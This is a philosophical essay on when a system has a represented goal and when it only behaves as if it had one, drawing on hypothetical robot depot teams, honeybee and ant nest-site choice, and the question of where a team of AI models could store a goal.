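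Histories of selection or learning help to explain error. A monkey that calls out at a shadow is mistaken because its call is still about leopards. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this ability to explain error as an advantage over other theories that try to explain meaning in natural terms. A more controversial consequence is that an organism's history affects what its present thoughts are about. If lightning struck a scrapyard and by chance assembled a perfect duplicate of the Plan team, a strictly historical theory would imply that the duplicate's record stands for nothing.

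These theories start with an internal state and explain what it is about. They don't imply that every product of selection has such a state. So even if selection determines content, and selection shaped the whole team to clear parcels, it doesn't follow that the team represents clearing parcels. The Fixed team's history can explain why six robots go to depot A, but the team has no state that could carry the content "100 parcels an hour".

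### Three tests on the robot teams

To find out which team has a represented goal, an investigator can change the arrivals, the lamps or the stored target. Every team starts with six robots at depot A and four at depot B, which is the best split for the usual arrivals. The table shows how many parcels an hour each team clears after each change, ignoring any backlog.

| Change | Fixed team | Lamp team | Plan team |
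|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals swap to 40 at A and 60 at B | 80 | 100 | 80, then 90, then 100 |
| Lamps stick at 60 for A and 40 for B after the swap | 80 | 80 | 80, then 90, then 100 |
| Someone changes the stored target from 100 to 110 | No target to change | No target to change | Leaves the best split and drops to 90 |

The swap works out as it did when arrivals changed every ten hours: only the Fixed team never adjusts.

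Next, a fault returns the lamps to their old reading while arrivals stay at 40 and 60. The Lamp team goes back to six and four and clears 80 parcels an hour for as long as the fault lasts. For a fair comparison, the Plan team also starts with six and four. It compares 80 with its target of 100, moves a robot, clears 90, moves another, and reaches its target. The Lamp team cannot detect that anything is wrong because it never checks its results against anything.

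Finally, an engineer opens the Plan team's memory and replaces 100 with 110. The team has four robots at A and six at B, and it is clearing every parcel that arrives. It is now ten parcels an hour short of its target, so it moves a robot. Whichever way the robot goes, the team clears only 90. It will keep trying other splits without success, because ten robots can't clear more than 100 parcels an hour. The depots and the reward rule haven't changed, but the team now pursues a different outcome and earns less reward.

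A lower target would also change the team's behaviour. Suppose the engineer writes 80 as the target and the arrivals swap back to 60 at A and 40 at B. With four robots at A and six at B, the team clears 80 parcels an hour and has no shortfall, so the robots stay where they are while 20 parcels an hour pile up at depot A.

An engineer can also change what the other teams do, by reprogramming one of the Fixed team's robots or putting a false number on a lamp, but this only alters where particular robots go. When the engineer changes the Plan team's target, the team's responses to many different patterns of arrivals change together, in ways that tend to bring about the new target where possible. This is good evidence that the number stands for the outcome the team pursues.

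A defender of the Lamp team might appeal to another idea of Millikan's, that a single state can both describe the world and direct behaviour. A lamp that shows 60 may represent that 60 parcels are arriving and also direct six robots to go there. On this reading the Lamp team does have a represented goal, but the goal is about where robots stand. The team still has no state that represents the number of parcels cleared, the quantity that selection or training shaped it to maximize. With the stuck lamps, the robots go exactly where the lamps direct them, and the team clears 80 parcels.

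Changing the target resembles a test that psychologists use on animals. Okasha describes Anthony Dickinson's version, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and the experimenter then conditions the rat to find the reward less attractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson classifies the behaviour as a habit. For behaviour to count as goal-directed, Dickinson also requires the animal to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. Okasha thinks this second requirement is too strict, since an animal might act on something like a desire without being able to learn which actions cause which results.

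### Why flexibility is not enough

When the investigator swapped the arrivals, the Lamp team adapted faster than the Plan team, but it did so by following a rule about lamps, much as the *Portia* spider follows its rule of thumb. If the swap had been the only test, the Lamp team would have looked like the best candidate for a represented goal.

Recovery from the stuck lamps doesn't prove that a team has a stored target either. Suppose the Lamp team's robots also have a rule, overriding the lamps, that a robot that finds no parcel waiting walks to the other depot. Six robots at A now share 40 parcels an hour, which isn't enough work for all of them. Two end up at B, where there is plenty to do, and the team clears 100 again. It has coped with a change in its environment and a broken instrument without a stored target.

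A system can also have a represented goal without always behaving flexibly. If arrivals never change, the Plan team reaches the best split and stays there, just as the Fixed team does.

Okasha suggests counting an animal's behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no other explanation is feasible. Some researchers think that certain birds meet this standard. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from their young, and they adjust the display to the predator's position and movement. Scrub jays delay hiding food if other birds are watching. But the standard depends on our ability to think of other explanations, and we could easily have overlooked the rule about idle robots. Okasha accepts that some judgement will always be necessary.

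People are also quick to see goals where there are none. Veit cites a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed adults an animation of two triangles and a circle moving around a square. The viewers attributed intentions to the shapes.

### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would deny that the contrast between as-if goals and represented goals is one between apparent and real goals. His *intentional stance*, which Veit quotes from a 1987 book, is a method of prediction. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. In Dennett's view, if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then the system has those beliefs and goals, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has them.

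In his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, Dennett adds an argument from evolution. There are many intermediate cases among living things, so a Darwinian shouldn't expect a principled line between literal and as-if talk about agents. Dennett calls the mixture of the two "a feature, not a bug". If this is right, the Lamp team has the goal of clearing parcels whenever assuming so predicts its behavior well, and the Plan team's stored number is just one way of implementing the same goal.

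Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains a thought experiment that counts against this view. In it, programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in a machine. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and produces the next line. The machine could converse as well as a human being, but it only looks up its responses. Block concludes that intelligent behaviour depends on how a system produces its responses, as well as on what the responses are.

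Block's argument about intelligence also applies to goals. Suppose only two patterns of arrivals are possible in any hour, 60 and 40 or 40 and 60, which makes 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible days. An engineer simulates the Plan team on all of them, stores every move in a table, and gives the table to a new team of robots. For one day, this Table team will do exactly what the Plan team would have done, including its slow response to each swap. But no state in the Table team stands for 100 parcels an hour. To make the Table team aim for 80 instead, the engineer would have to change entries throughout the table, whereas the Plan team would need only one number changed.

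One common reply to Block, that the conversation machine would have to be impossibly large, doesn't work for the depots, because the Table team's table would fit on a phone. Dennett also objects to far-fetched cases, writing of a different thought experiment in the same review that "logical possibility is just not interesting here".

A better reply is that the Table team imitates the Plan team only in the cases that the engineer has stored. The table has no entry for what to do after 24 hours, or if 50 parcels arrive at each depot, while the Plan team carries on as before. The intentional stance therefore works for the Plan team over a wider range of conditions. Dennett could also point out that the table works only because the engineer wrote it using a system that has a goal. Both points are fair, but anyone who makes them accepts that two teams can behave identically for a day while only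 one of them contains a represented goal.

Carroll asked Okasha whether a large language model has a different level of agency from a very big lookup table. Okasha didn't know. The intuitive answer was that such models are intelligent only in the as-if sense, but Okasha worried that this might be a human prejudice. At least one difference is clear: a language model has far too few weights to store a separate answer for every possible prompt, so it must compute its answers in some other way. That makes it unlike Block's machine, but doesn't show whether any of its internal states represents a goal.

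Dennett's later work offers a partial reconciliation. *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The description can be useful even if it omits some details and gets others wrong. By this standard, an as-if goal can be an objective feature of a system's behaviour rather than just a convenient story for an observer.

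But Dennett's standard also separates the robot teams. "Six robots at A and four at B" already describes the Fixed team completely, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. The assumption that the Lamp team is trying to clear as many parcels as possible works well until the lamps stick. That assumption then predicts a recovery that doesn't happen, whereas "the robots divide in proportion to the lamps" predicts the drop to 80. For the Plan team, the shortest description that covers all three tests has to mention the stored target. So someone who accepts Dennett's standard still has a reason to distinguish a represented goal from other as-if goals, provided that the relevant predictions include what happens when instruments fail or engineers alter internal states.

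Dennett and Block would probably still disagree about the Table team during its one day of perfect imitation. Block can say that the way the team works means it has no goal. Dennett can accept Block's account of how it works but deny that this settles whether it has a goal. This part of the dispute is about what the word "goal" should mean, and more tests on the robots won't resolve it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of case, but points out that a vague boundary can have clear cases on both sides. The Fixed team and the Plan team look like clear cases.

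Okasha also notes that if a creature behaves in every respect as if it had real intentions, behavioural experiments can't show that it lacks them. It is easier to find out whether a system has a represented goal, because that depends on an internal state that investigators may be able to find and change. They can do this easily in the Plan team, where the target is a number in a known place. A team of trained neural networks probably won't store its target this way, so an investigator would first have to work out which states, if any, represent it.

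## Insect colonies as a test case

Researchers can observe far more of the inner workings of a honeybee swarm than of a trained neural network. They can mark a bee with paint, film its dances and record the signals it gives and receives. Insect colonies are also the standard example of groups that selection has shaped to maximize one quantity, the colony's reproductive success. They are imperfect maximizers, partly because queens and workers can have conflicting reproductive interests, but all members need a good nest when the colony has to move.

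### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

A strong honeybee colony divides in late spring or early summer. The queen and about half the workers leave the hive and cluster on a nearby branch in a swarm of up to 10,000 bees. Several hundred of them act as scouts. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how the scouts find a dozen or more possible homes and settle on one.

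The scouts search independently. A first-rate site is a cavity of more than 20 litres with a small, south-facing entrance several metres above the ground. A scout that finds an acceptable site returns to the cluster and performs a *waggle dance*, in which it runs forward while shaking its abdomen, circles back and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. Scouts perform more circuits for better sites, and may perform about a dozen for a mediocre site and 100 or more for an excellent one.

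Other scouts follow the dance, fly to the site and inspect it, and they dance for it only if they find it good enough. Each scout revisits its site several times, and its dance gets about 15 circuits shorter after each visit. This shortening magnifies the differences between sites. A scout that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one that starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. The first scout's initial dance is three times as long as the second's, but its total is seven times as large. Better sites therefore gain recruits faster, and scouts abandon poorer sites sooner.

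A swarm can leave before all its dancers agree on a site. When Seeley, Visscher and Passino offered swarms two identical, excellent boxes on a nearly treeless island off Maine, the swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. Preparations for flight began once about 15 scouts were at one box at the same time, a threshold called the *quorum*. When scouts sense a quorum, they return to the cluster and make a high-pitched piping signal, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

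To test this explanation, the researchers put five good boxes close together, so that the scouts visiting the spot spread out among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave after a scout found the spot, compared with 196 minutes when there was one box.

The process usually leads to a good choice. When swarms were offered one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, they chose the large one in four of five trials, although scouts never found it first.

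### Stop signals

Scouts also interrupt one another's dances with a *stop signal*, in which one scout butts another with its head and produces a brief vibration of about 350 hertz. A single signal rarely has an immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2012) investigates which scouts signal to which.

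They first filmed 40 dancers on two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. This could be a coincidence if signals become more common as a dance goes on, but then long dances should attract many signals by the middle. To test this, the researchers recorded 109 dances on three more swarms. The 525 signals in them clustered near the end, even in long dances.

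Next, they gave two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and painted scouts that visited one box pink and those that visited the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once piping began, dancers received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. In two further swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of 38 dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% of 74 dancers when there were two boxes.

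Supporters of each site therefore suppress dancing for the other, which researchers call *cross inhibition*. Seeley and colleagues used differential equations to work out what this does for the swarm. A simple equation of this type gives the rate of change of a, the share of scouts committed to site A:

da/dt = γu + ρau − αa − σab

Here u is the share of uncommitted scouts and b is the share committed to site B. The four terms stand for scouts that discover A themselves, scouts that A's supporters recruit, scouts that abandon A, and scouts that give up because B's supporters stop them.

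Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and σ is 1. Each site then loses supporters to stop signals at a rate of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of all scouts per unit of time. That is a fifth of A's supporters but two-fifths of B's, so A's lead tends to grow. If scouts instead stopped every dancer they met, regardless of site, both sites would lose the same fraction of their supporters and A would gain no advantage.

In the models, indiscriminate stop signals leave a swarm deadlocked between two equally good sites. Targeted signals break the deadlock if they are frequent enough, and the swarm picks one of the sites at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm is expected to choose it. The observations of which bees signal to which are strong evidence of cross inhibition. But Seeley and colleagues did not block or add signals, so the claim that cross inhibition prevents deadlock depends on the models.

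### Ant colonies and decoys

When something destroys a *Temnothorax* ant colony's nest, scouts look for another and recruit nestmates to it. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, attributes the colony's choice to two rules that individual ants follow. An ant waits longer before recruiting to a poorer nest, and once enough ants have gathered at a nest, they begin carrying the rest of the colony there.

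Biologists have used these ants to test whether a colony chooses as a single maximizing agent would. Suppose an agent is indifferent between nests A and B. Adding a third nest that is clearly worse than B gives the agent no reason to start preferring B to A. Yet people and other animals often respond to such a *decoy* by favouring the option that is clearly better than it.

In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) offered ant colonies a choice between a dark nest with a large entrance and a brighter nest with a small one. The ants prefer darkness and small entrances, so each nest had one advantage. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the 26 colonies split about equally between the two.

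Edwards and Pratt then added one of two decoys. The first was as dark as A, at 40 lux, but had an even larger entrance, 9.5 millimetres wide. It was worse than A but not clearly worse than B. The second had the same 1.6-millimetre entrance as B but was brighter, at 300 lux, so it was worse than B but not clearly worse than A. Neither decoy changed the colonies' preferences between A and B. With 26 colonies, chance can easily shift an even split by two or three colonies, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

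In one experiment, ant colonies behaved more like a single maximizing agent than their own members did. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and intact colonies the same difficult choice between two nests. The isolated ants switched their preference depending on their experience of a decoy, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same.

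Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony typically knows about only one nest, so it can't make a misleading comparison. An experiment by Elva Robinson and colleagues shows how a colony can still choose well. They placed a poor nest nearby and a good nest further away. The University of Bristol reports that 41% of the ants that first visited the poor nest later switched to the good one, but only 3% switched the other way. If 80 ants found the poor nest first and 20 found the good one, about 52 would end up at the good nest at these rates, and few of the ants would have compared the two. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014) reports a later experiment in which colonies could compare two nests even when no ant was allowed to visit both.

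Colonies also spend their time more sensibly than lone ants do. When two nests are similar in quality, the choice matters less, so the ants should decide faster. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) reports that colonies did so, while lone ants took longer over similar nests than over dissimilar ones.

None of this makes colonies rational in general. Recruitment involves positive feedback, since recruits bring in more recruits. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) argues that this feedback can lead to apparently irrational choices. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) cites a perceptual task in which colonies beat single ants when the task was hard but lost to them when it was easy. An isolated ant also has to do alone a job that it normally shares. And individual insects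 don't always fall for decoys. Armand (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, found no such effect with flowers that offered no reward.

Still, the decoy experiments give us reason not to infer a represented goal from consistent choices. If Pratt is right, the colony chooses consistently because its members mostly don't rank nests, and not because the colony has a ranking that it consults.

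### Options, standards and fitness

Here, one could confuse a record of the options, a standard for judging them, and the quantity that selection maximizes.

| | Honeybee swarm | *Temnothorax* colony |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the options | Number of scouts supporting each site | Number of ants supporting each nest |
| Standard for a good site | Each scout's response to volume, entrance and height | Each ant's response to darkness and entrance size |
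| Quantity that selection maximizes | Colony fitness, with no known internal state that stands for it | The same |

The record is a good candidate for a colony-level representation. Its vehicle is the number of scouts committed to a site, and its content is roughly how good that site is, though theories of content may differ over the details. It affects what the swarm does, because a quorum triggers piping. It can also be wrong, as it presumably was in the one trial where the swarm passed over the 40-litre box. It would belong to the colony rather than to any one scout, because no scout needs to know the numbers for all the sites.

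But this record works like the lamps in the Lamp team. It shows how promising each site is without specifying an outcome for the swarm to bring about.

The quorum looks more like the Plan team's target, since it is a number that has to be reached. But the Plan team moves robots *because* it is short of its target, and there is no sign that scouts work to make up a shortfall in the quorum. The quorum seems to be a rule for when to stop deliberating. How long a scout dances depends on the quality of its site and how often it has already danced, and in the experiment with five boxes, the scouts did not gather at one box to complete a quorum. In one trial, no box ever held more than ten scouts at once.

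The standard comes closest to a represented goal. Robinson suggests that each ant has its own "threshold of acceptability". If an ant compares each nest with a stored threshold and keeps searching until one passes, it is doing something like what the Plan team does, and its goal would be a nest at least that good. But an ant might have no stored threshold and just recruit more readily the darker the nest is, which would make it more like the Lamp team. The experimenters didn't examine the ants' brains, so these experiments can't show which is true. Either way, the standard is inside each ant, and the colony has many copies of it (with some variation) instead of one.

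Fitness is also distinct from what the scouts respond to. Seeley, Visscher and Passino note that a colony needs room to rear young and store food, which probably explains why selection favoured scouts that like large cavities. But if an experimenter hung a perfect 40-litre box in a tree that was about to be felled, the scouts would presumably dance for it as vigorously as ever. They respond to features that went with survival in the past, much as plankton respond to light although the danger comes from predators.

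Selection also seems to have shaped how the scouts' behaviour fits together. Seeley, Visscher and Passino simulated swarms with different quorums. Decisions were fast but often inaccurate with small quorums, and slow but accurate with large ones. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees gave a good balance, and real scouts start preparing for flight at 10 to 20. The simulated swarms also did best when scouts shortened their dances by 15 to 20 circuits per visit, close to the real figure of 15. If dances shortened more slowly than in nature, quorums formed at several sites and the decision failed. The whole swarm thus shows a design-like pattern, although each bee can follow its own rule without anything in the swarm representing the balance between speed and accuracy.

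### Is the colony a mind made of insects?

Seeley and colleagues point out that a swarm's decision closely resembles Usher and McClelland's 2001 model of decisions in primate brains. In the model, separate populations of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for different options. Each population's activity leaks away over time and inhibits the others, and the brain chooses the option whose population first reaches a threshold. In a swarm, scouts take the place of neurons. Abandoning a site corresponds to the leak, stop signals to the inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

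Passino, Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Swarm cognition in honey bees*, add that swarms and vertebrate brains both process information in parallel and have a memory spread over many units. Bose, Reina and Marshall (2017), in *Collective decision-making*, argue for "deep parallels" between decisions by individuals and by groups, including sensitivity to the value of the options as well as to the differences between them. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018) suggests that honeybee colonies may obey the same laws that relate stimulus to response in organisms from humans to single-celled moulds, even though no individual bee encodes those laws.

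Sceptics reply that the members' states and signals explain everything. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models house-hunting ants that recruit to a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. This rule was enough to account for the colony's choices, without any ant comparing nests. Once we have described the ants, a colony-level mind seems to add nothing to the explanation. The philosopher Robert Rupert argues against group minds in general on much the same grounds.

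As an objection to the colony's record, this reply would also apply to brains. A complete account of a brain's neurons would explain its decisions, but few people would conclude that the brain holds no information about its options. The number of scouts at a site has an effect that no single scout has, and we need that number to explain why the swarm leaves when it does.

The reply is much stronger against a colony-level *goal*, because a single ant, unlike a neuron, can choose a nest. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* (Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer, 2010) reports that one worker can make the colony's decision if it has access to all the options, though it is more prone to systematic errors than the colony. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) notes that the brains of colony members closely resemble those of solitary insects.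 So each ant can have a complete standard for judging nests, and we don't need to attribute a separate one to the colony.

A swarm's likeness to neural models doesn't show that it has goals, because those models don't describe goals either. Neuroscientists use them to explain, for example, how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the model, competing populations of neurons accumulate evidence about the dots. The monkey makes the judgement to get a sip of juice, but that goal lies outside the model. A swarm could therefore match the model perfectly and still represent only its options.

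A colony also has no obvious place to store a goal of its own. Brains can store what they learn in lasting connections between particular neurons. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* contrasts these stable, adjustable circuits with the temporary, anonymous and noisy links between animals in a group. It adds that the animals' own cognitive abilities may make up for these poor connections.

### An experiment to tell the two views apart

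A test of flexibility wouldn't settle whether a colony has goals of its own, just as it didn't for the robot teams. *Collective intelligence* (2024) applies William James's idea of intelligence, the ability to reach the same goal by different means, to groups. But ants with fixed thresholds could do that just by continuing to search.

A better experiment would change the colony's standard and then find out where the change took place. Sasaki and Pratt have done something like the first half. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* (2013) reports that they made 26 colonies choose between nests that differed only in entrance size. After this experience, the number of these colonies that preferred a nest with a small entrance to a dark one rose from 10 to 17. Another 28 colonies had to choose by light level, and the number that preferred the dark nest rose from 16 to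 19, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The second half would test the ants of a retrained colony one at a time. An investigator could offer each ant a single nest, to avoid the comparisons that confuse lone ants, and measure how readily it accepts the nest and recruits others to it. If these responses have changed, and a simulation using only the new responses and the quorum rule reproduces the colony's new preference, then the members hold the standard. If the responses haven't changed but the colony still chooses differently, the standard must depend on how the colony is organized.

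Exchanging ants between trained and untrained colonies would test whether the standard lies in the individual ants or in the colony's organization. If it lies in the ants, the preference should move with them, and a colony of half trained and half untrained ants should show an intermediate preference. If it lies in the organization, untrained ants that take over the roles of trained ones should collectively make the trained colony's choices, but still respond as before when tested alone.

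The investigator would have to test the newcomers quickly, because members adjust to the colony they are in. Shaffer (2014) found that ants from starved colonies were more likely to explore and to recruit nestmates to food than ants from well-fed ones. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* (2021) reports that honeybees' reactions to stop signals also vary with colony size. Someone who watched only the colony might attribute such changes to a colony-level goal, when the colony's condition had altered the rules its members follow.

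Training might leave each ant's response to nests unchanged but lead the ants that care most about entrance size to do more of the scouting. The colony's standard would then lie in the mix of active scouts rather than in any single ant. If the investigator could reset the colony's preference across many different nests by changing that mix, as the engineer reset the Plan team by changing one number, the colony would have a serious candidate for a represented goal of its own.

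## Where an AI collective could hold a goal

Biologists can't yet tell where an ant colony stores its standard for a good nest. Engineers who build a team of AI models can often decide where the team stores a goal, and they can read and edit whatever they put there.

Suppose a team of language models has to translate a large program from one programming language into another. The program comes with 500 tests, and the developers want all of them to pass. At least four arrangements could produce this result.

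### Four arrangements

The developers can give the whole job to one member, an *orchestrator*, which divides the work and directs sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets a narrow instruction, such as to translate one function without changing what it does. If only 480 tests pass, the orchestrator sends out more sub-agents to work on the 20 that fail. The "CEO" agent that Zarov and colleagues trained has a similar role. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI collectives could be more centralized than human organizations, because an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee directly instead of through layers of managers.

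The orchestrator has a represented goal, because its instruction stands for an outcome, guides what it does, and can go unmet. But the goal belongs to the orchestrator, not the team. The sub-agents extend the orchestrator's reach, roughly as workers extend the queen's in Twyman and Gardner's model of queen control.

Alternatively, the developers can give the full instruction to every member. Each of twenty instances of one model is told that 500 tests have to pass, runs the tests and decides what to do next. Training on a shared reward might have a similar effect without any instruction, if each member learns to represent the team's success and work towards it. Each member then has a *collective-regarding goal*, meaning that the individual member represents a goal whose content is the good of the group. A footballer who wants the team to win has one too. The twenty members represent goals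 with the same content, but none of these goals is the collective's own, because a member removed from the team would keep its goal.

Instances of one model also share their weights. If training has put the goal in those weights, an engineer could redirect all twenty members by editing one file, much as changing one number redirected the Plan team. That makes the goal look more like a single thing. But one instance working alone would have the same weights and the same goal, so it seems more accurate to attribute the goal to the model than to the team.

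A shared record can also hold the goal, as in the Plan team. Suppose a file lists the 500 tests and shows which ones pass. Every member has the same general instruction to take a failing test from the list, work on it until it passes, and then stop. The server starts new members as long as any test is failing. No member needs to know how many tests there are or what the program is for.

This list is a represented goal. It represents an outcome in which every listed test passes, the team works until that happens, and a test that nobody can fix stays on the list as unfinished. It is also the best candidate of the four for a goal of the collective's own, since no member has it and it guides the team whoever the members are. The developers wrote the list, but the goal isn't merely theirs, because the team would keep working from the old list if they changed their minds and forgot to edit the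 file.

Finally, there may be no such goal anywhere. In this case, one model translates each function, another corrects the syntax, and another tidies the result. Their fixed instructions don't mention the tests or the whole program. The developers found these instructions by trying many versions and keeping the ones whose output passed the most tests on earlier programs. This pipeline has a group-level maximand and a design-like pattern. Each model may represent a small goal of its own, such as code without syntax errors, but nothing in the pipeline represents the goal of 500 passing tests, and it finishes even if 20 tests fail.

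Genewein and colleagues also describe markets of AI agents, which could be a much larger example. Agents would buy and sell services for their own local reasons, and prices would direct resources to where they are useful even if nobody aimed for that result.

### Training together and acting apart

Engineers can unintentionally build a team that has no team goal at run time. A common way to train cooperative agents is *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, a central program uses information about the whole team. At run time, each member acts only on what it can observe.

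In one version, the central program is a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the team's reward from all the members' observations o and actions a. Its prediction is Q(o, a). To judge what member i did, the training procedure compares this prediction with what the critic would expect on average if i had chosen afresh and everyone else had acted in the same way:

advantage of i's action = Q(o, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | oᵢ) × Q(o, a with i's action replaced by b)

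Here πᵢ(b | oᵢ) is the probability that i's policy chooses action b given i's own observation oᵢ, and the sum runs over all the actions open to i.

For example, suppose robots 1 to 5 go to depot A, robots 7 to 10 go to depot B, and robot 6 still chooses at random. The team clears 100 parcels if robot 6 goes to A and 90 if it goes to B. The average is 95, so an accurate critic gives A an advantage of +5 and B an advantage of −5, and training makes robot 6 more likely to choose A. Now suppose robot 6 has settled on A and robot 7 chooses at random. Depot A already has all the robots it needs, so B now has the +5 advantage and robot 7 learns to choose B.

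After enough training, robot 6's policy is to go to A and robot 7's is to go to B. The engineers then remove the critic, because the robots don't need it to act. This leaves the Fixed team. Only the critic estimated how many parcels the team would clear, and it had no target either.

The same can happen without a critic. In Jha and colleagues' method, the members never need to see the advantage that the training procedure assigns them.

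Even while a critic is present, it can be hard to find a part of the system that tries to maximize the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a simple system with one critic and one *actor*, which chooses actions. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither tries to maximize the reward itself, although the pair as a whole seems to pursue it.

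Centralized training doesn't always remove the goal. If arrivals vary, and the robots can see how many parcels are waiting and remember what they did, training may favour policies that keep track of a shortfall. Language models, unlike the robots, have already learned from a great deal of text about teams and their aims. Training them on a team reward might strengthen an existing representation of the team's success, with a copy in every member, instead of producing a rule with no goal in it.

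### List and Pettit's conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential theory of when a group is an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions. An agent must have:

- representational states, which encode how things are
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be
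- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit regard these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient.

The translation team with the shared list seems to meet all three conditions. The marks showing which tests pass are representational states, the requirement that every test pass is a motivational state, and the members act on both. The pipeline doesn't meet the second condition if a motivational state has to be an actual state somewhere in the system.

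List's argument that group agents are real doesn't depend on finding such a state. He claims that social scientists can't make sense of some organizations without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model firms as rational agents, and List thinks a profit-maximizing firm may fit that model better than any human does. He argues that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in believing that it really has that property. This is a reasonable argument for taking group agents seriously, but it doesn't establish where a group's motivational states are, and an as-if goal might explain the same behaviour equally well.

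List doesn't think every group that cooperates is an agent. When workers go on strike or villagers provide a public good together, the agents are still the individuals. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* makes a similar point about solving problems. When we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the solution, even if none of them could have done it alone.

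*From AGI to ASI* applies List and Pettit's theory to AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from *AGI*, meaning AI with roughly the abilities of a typical person, to *ASI*, which would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. One route is for many AGI agents to form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, which they write "may possess representational and motivational states distinct from their constituents". Developers could design such groups, or the groups could emerge from markets for AI services. Genewein and colleagues also think that specialization may make agents more efficient, and that group agency could easily emerge from the coordination specialists need.

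Genewein and colleagues mostly discuss what a group could do. Agents that divide their work well might solve problems that none could solve alone, but List's examples of strikers and villagers show that people can coordinate without forming a group agent. Genewein and colleagues don't specify where a group's motivational states would be, and they say that emergence in multi-agent systems is poorly understood. Their work gives us some reason to expect very capable AI collectives, but much less reason to expect them to have goals of their own.

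### How a group can adopt a goal that most members reject

List and Pettit have a more specific reason for thinking that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. In a review of Huebner's book *Macrocognition*, Blomberg explains it using the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

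| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant breach it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. Most of the judges think there was a contract, most think there was a breach, and most think the defendant isn't liable. This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*. The court can avoid it by voting only on the two premises and deriving the conclusion from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

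The judges' dilemma is about beliefs, but the same thing can happen with goals. Suppose the Plan team's target is 90 parcels an hour, and three planning agents are deciding whether to raise it to 100. They will raise it only if ten robots can clear 100 parcels an hour and the extra parcels are worth the electricity. Agent 1 thinks the higher target is feasible but not worth the electricity. Agent 2 thinks it would be worth the electricity but isn't feasible. Agent 3 thinks it is feasible and worth the electricity. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the voting program writes 100 into the shared record, and the robots start working towards it.

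Two of the three planners now think the team has the wrong target. An investigator who asked each planner which target it preferred and took the majority answer would misidentify the team's goal. The investigator would instead have to read the record, or know both the votes on the premises and the rule for combining them.

The result depends on honest voting. If agent 1 cares about the outcome, it can vote against feasibility even though it believes the target is feasible. Only agent 3 then votes for that premise, the target stays at 90, and the team does what most planners wanted. A gap between the group's goal and the majority's is therefore more likely to last if agents report their beliefs sincerely than if they vote strategically.

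### Rupert's objection

Some philosophers deny that groups literally have goals. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes Velasquez's view that only individual people have real intentions, because each has a conscious mind. On this view, groups have intentions only in an as-if sense. Velasquez may be right about conscious intentions, but a goal can be represented without being conscious.

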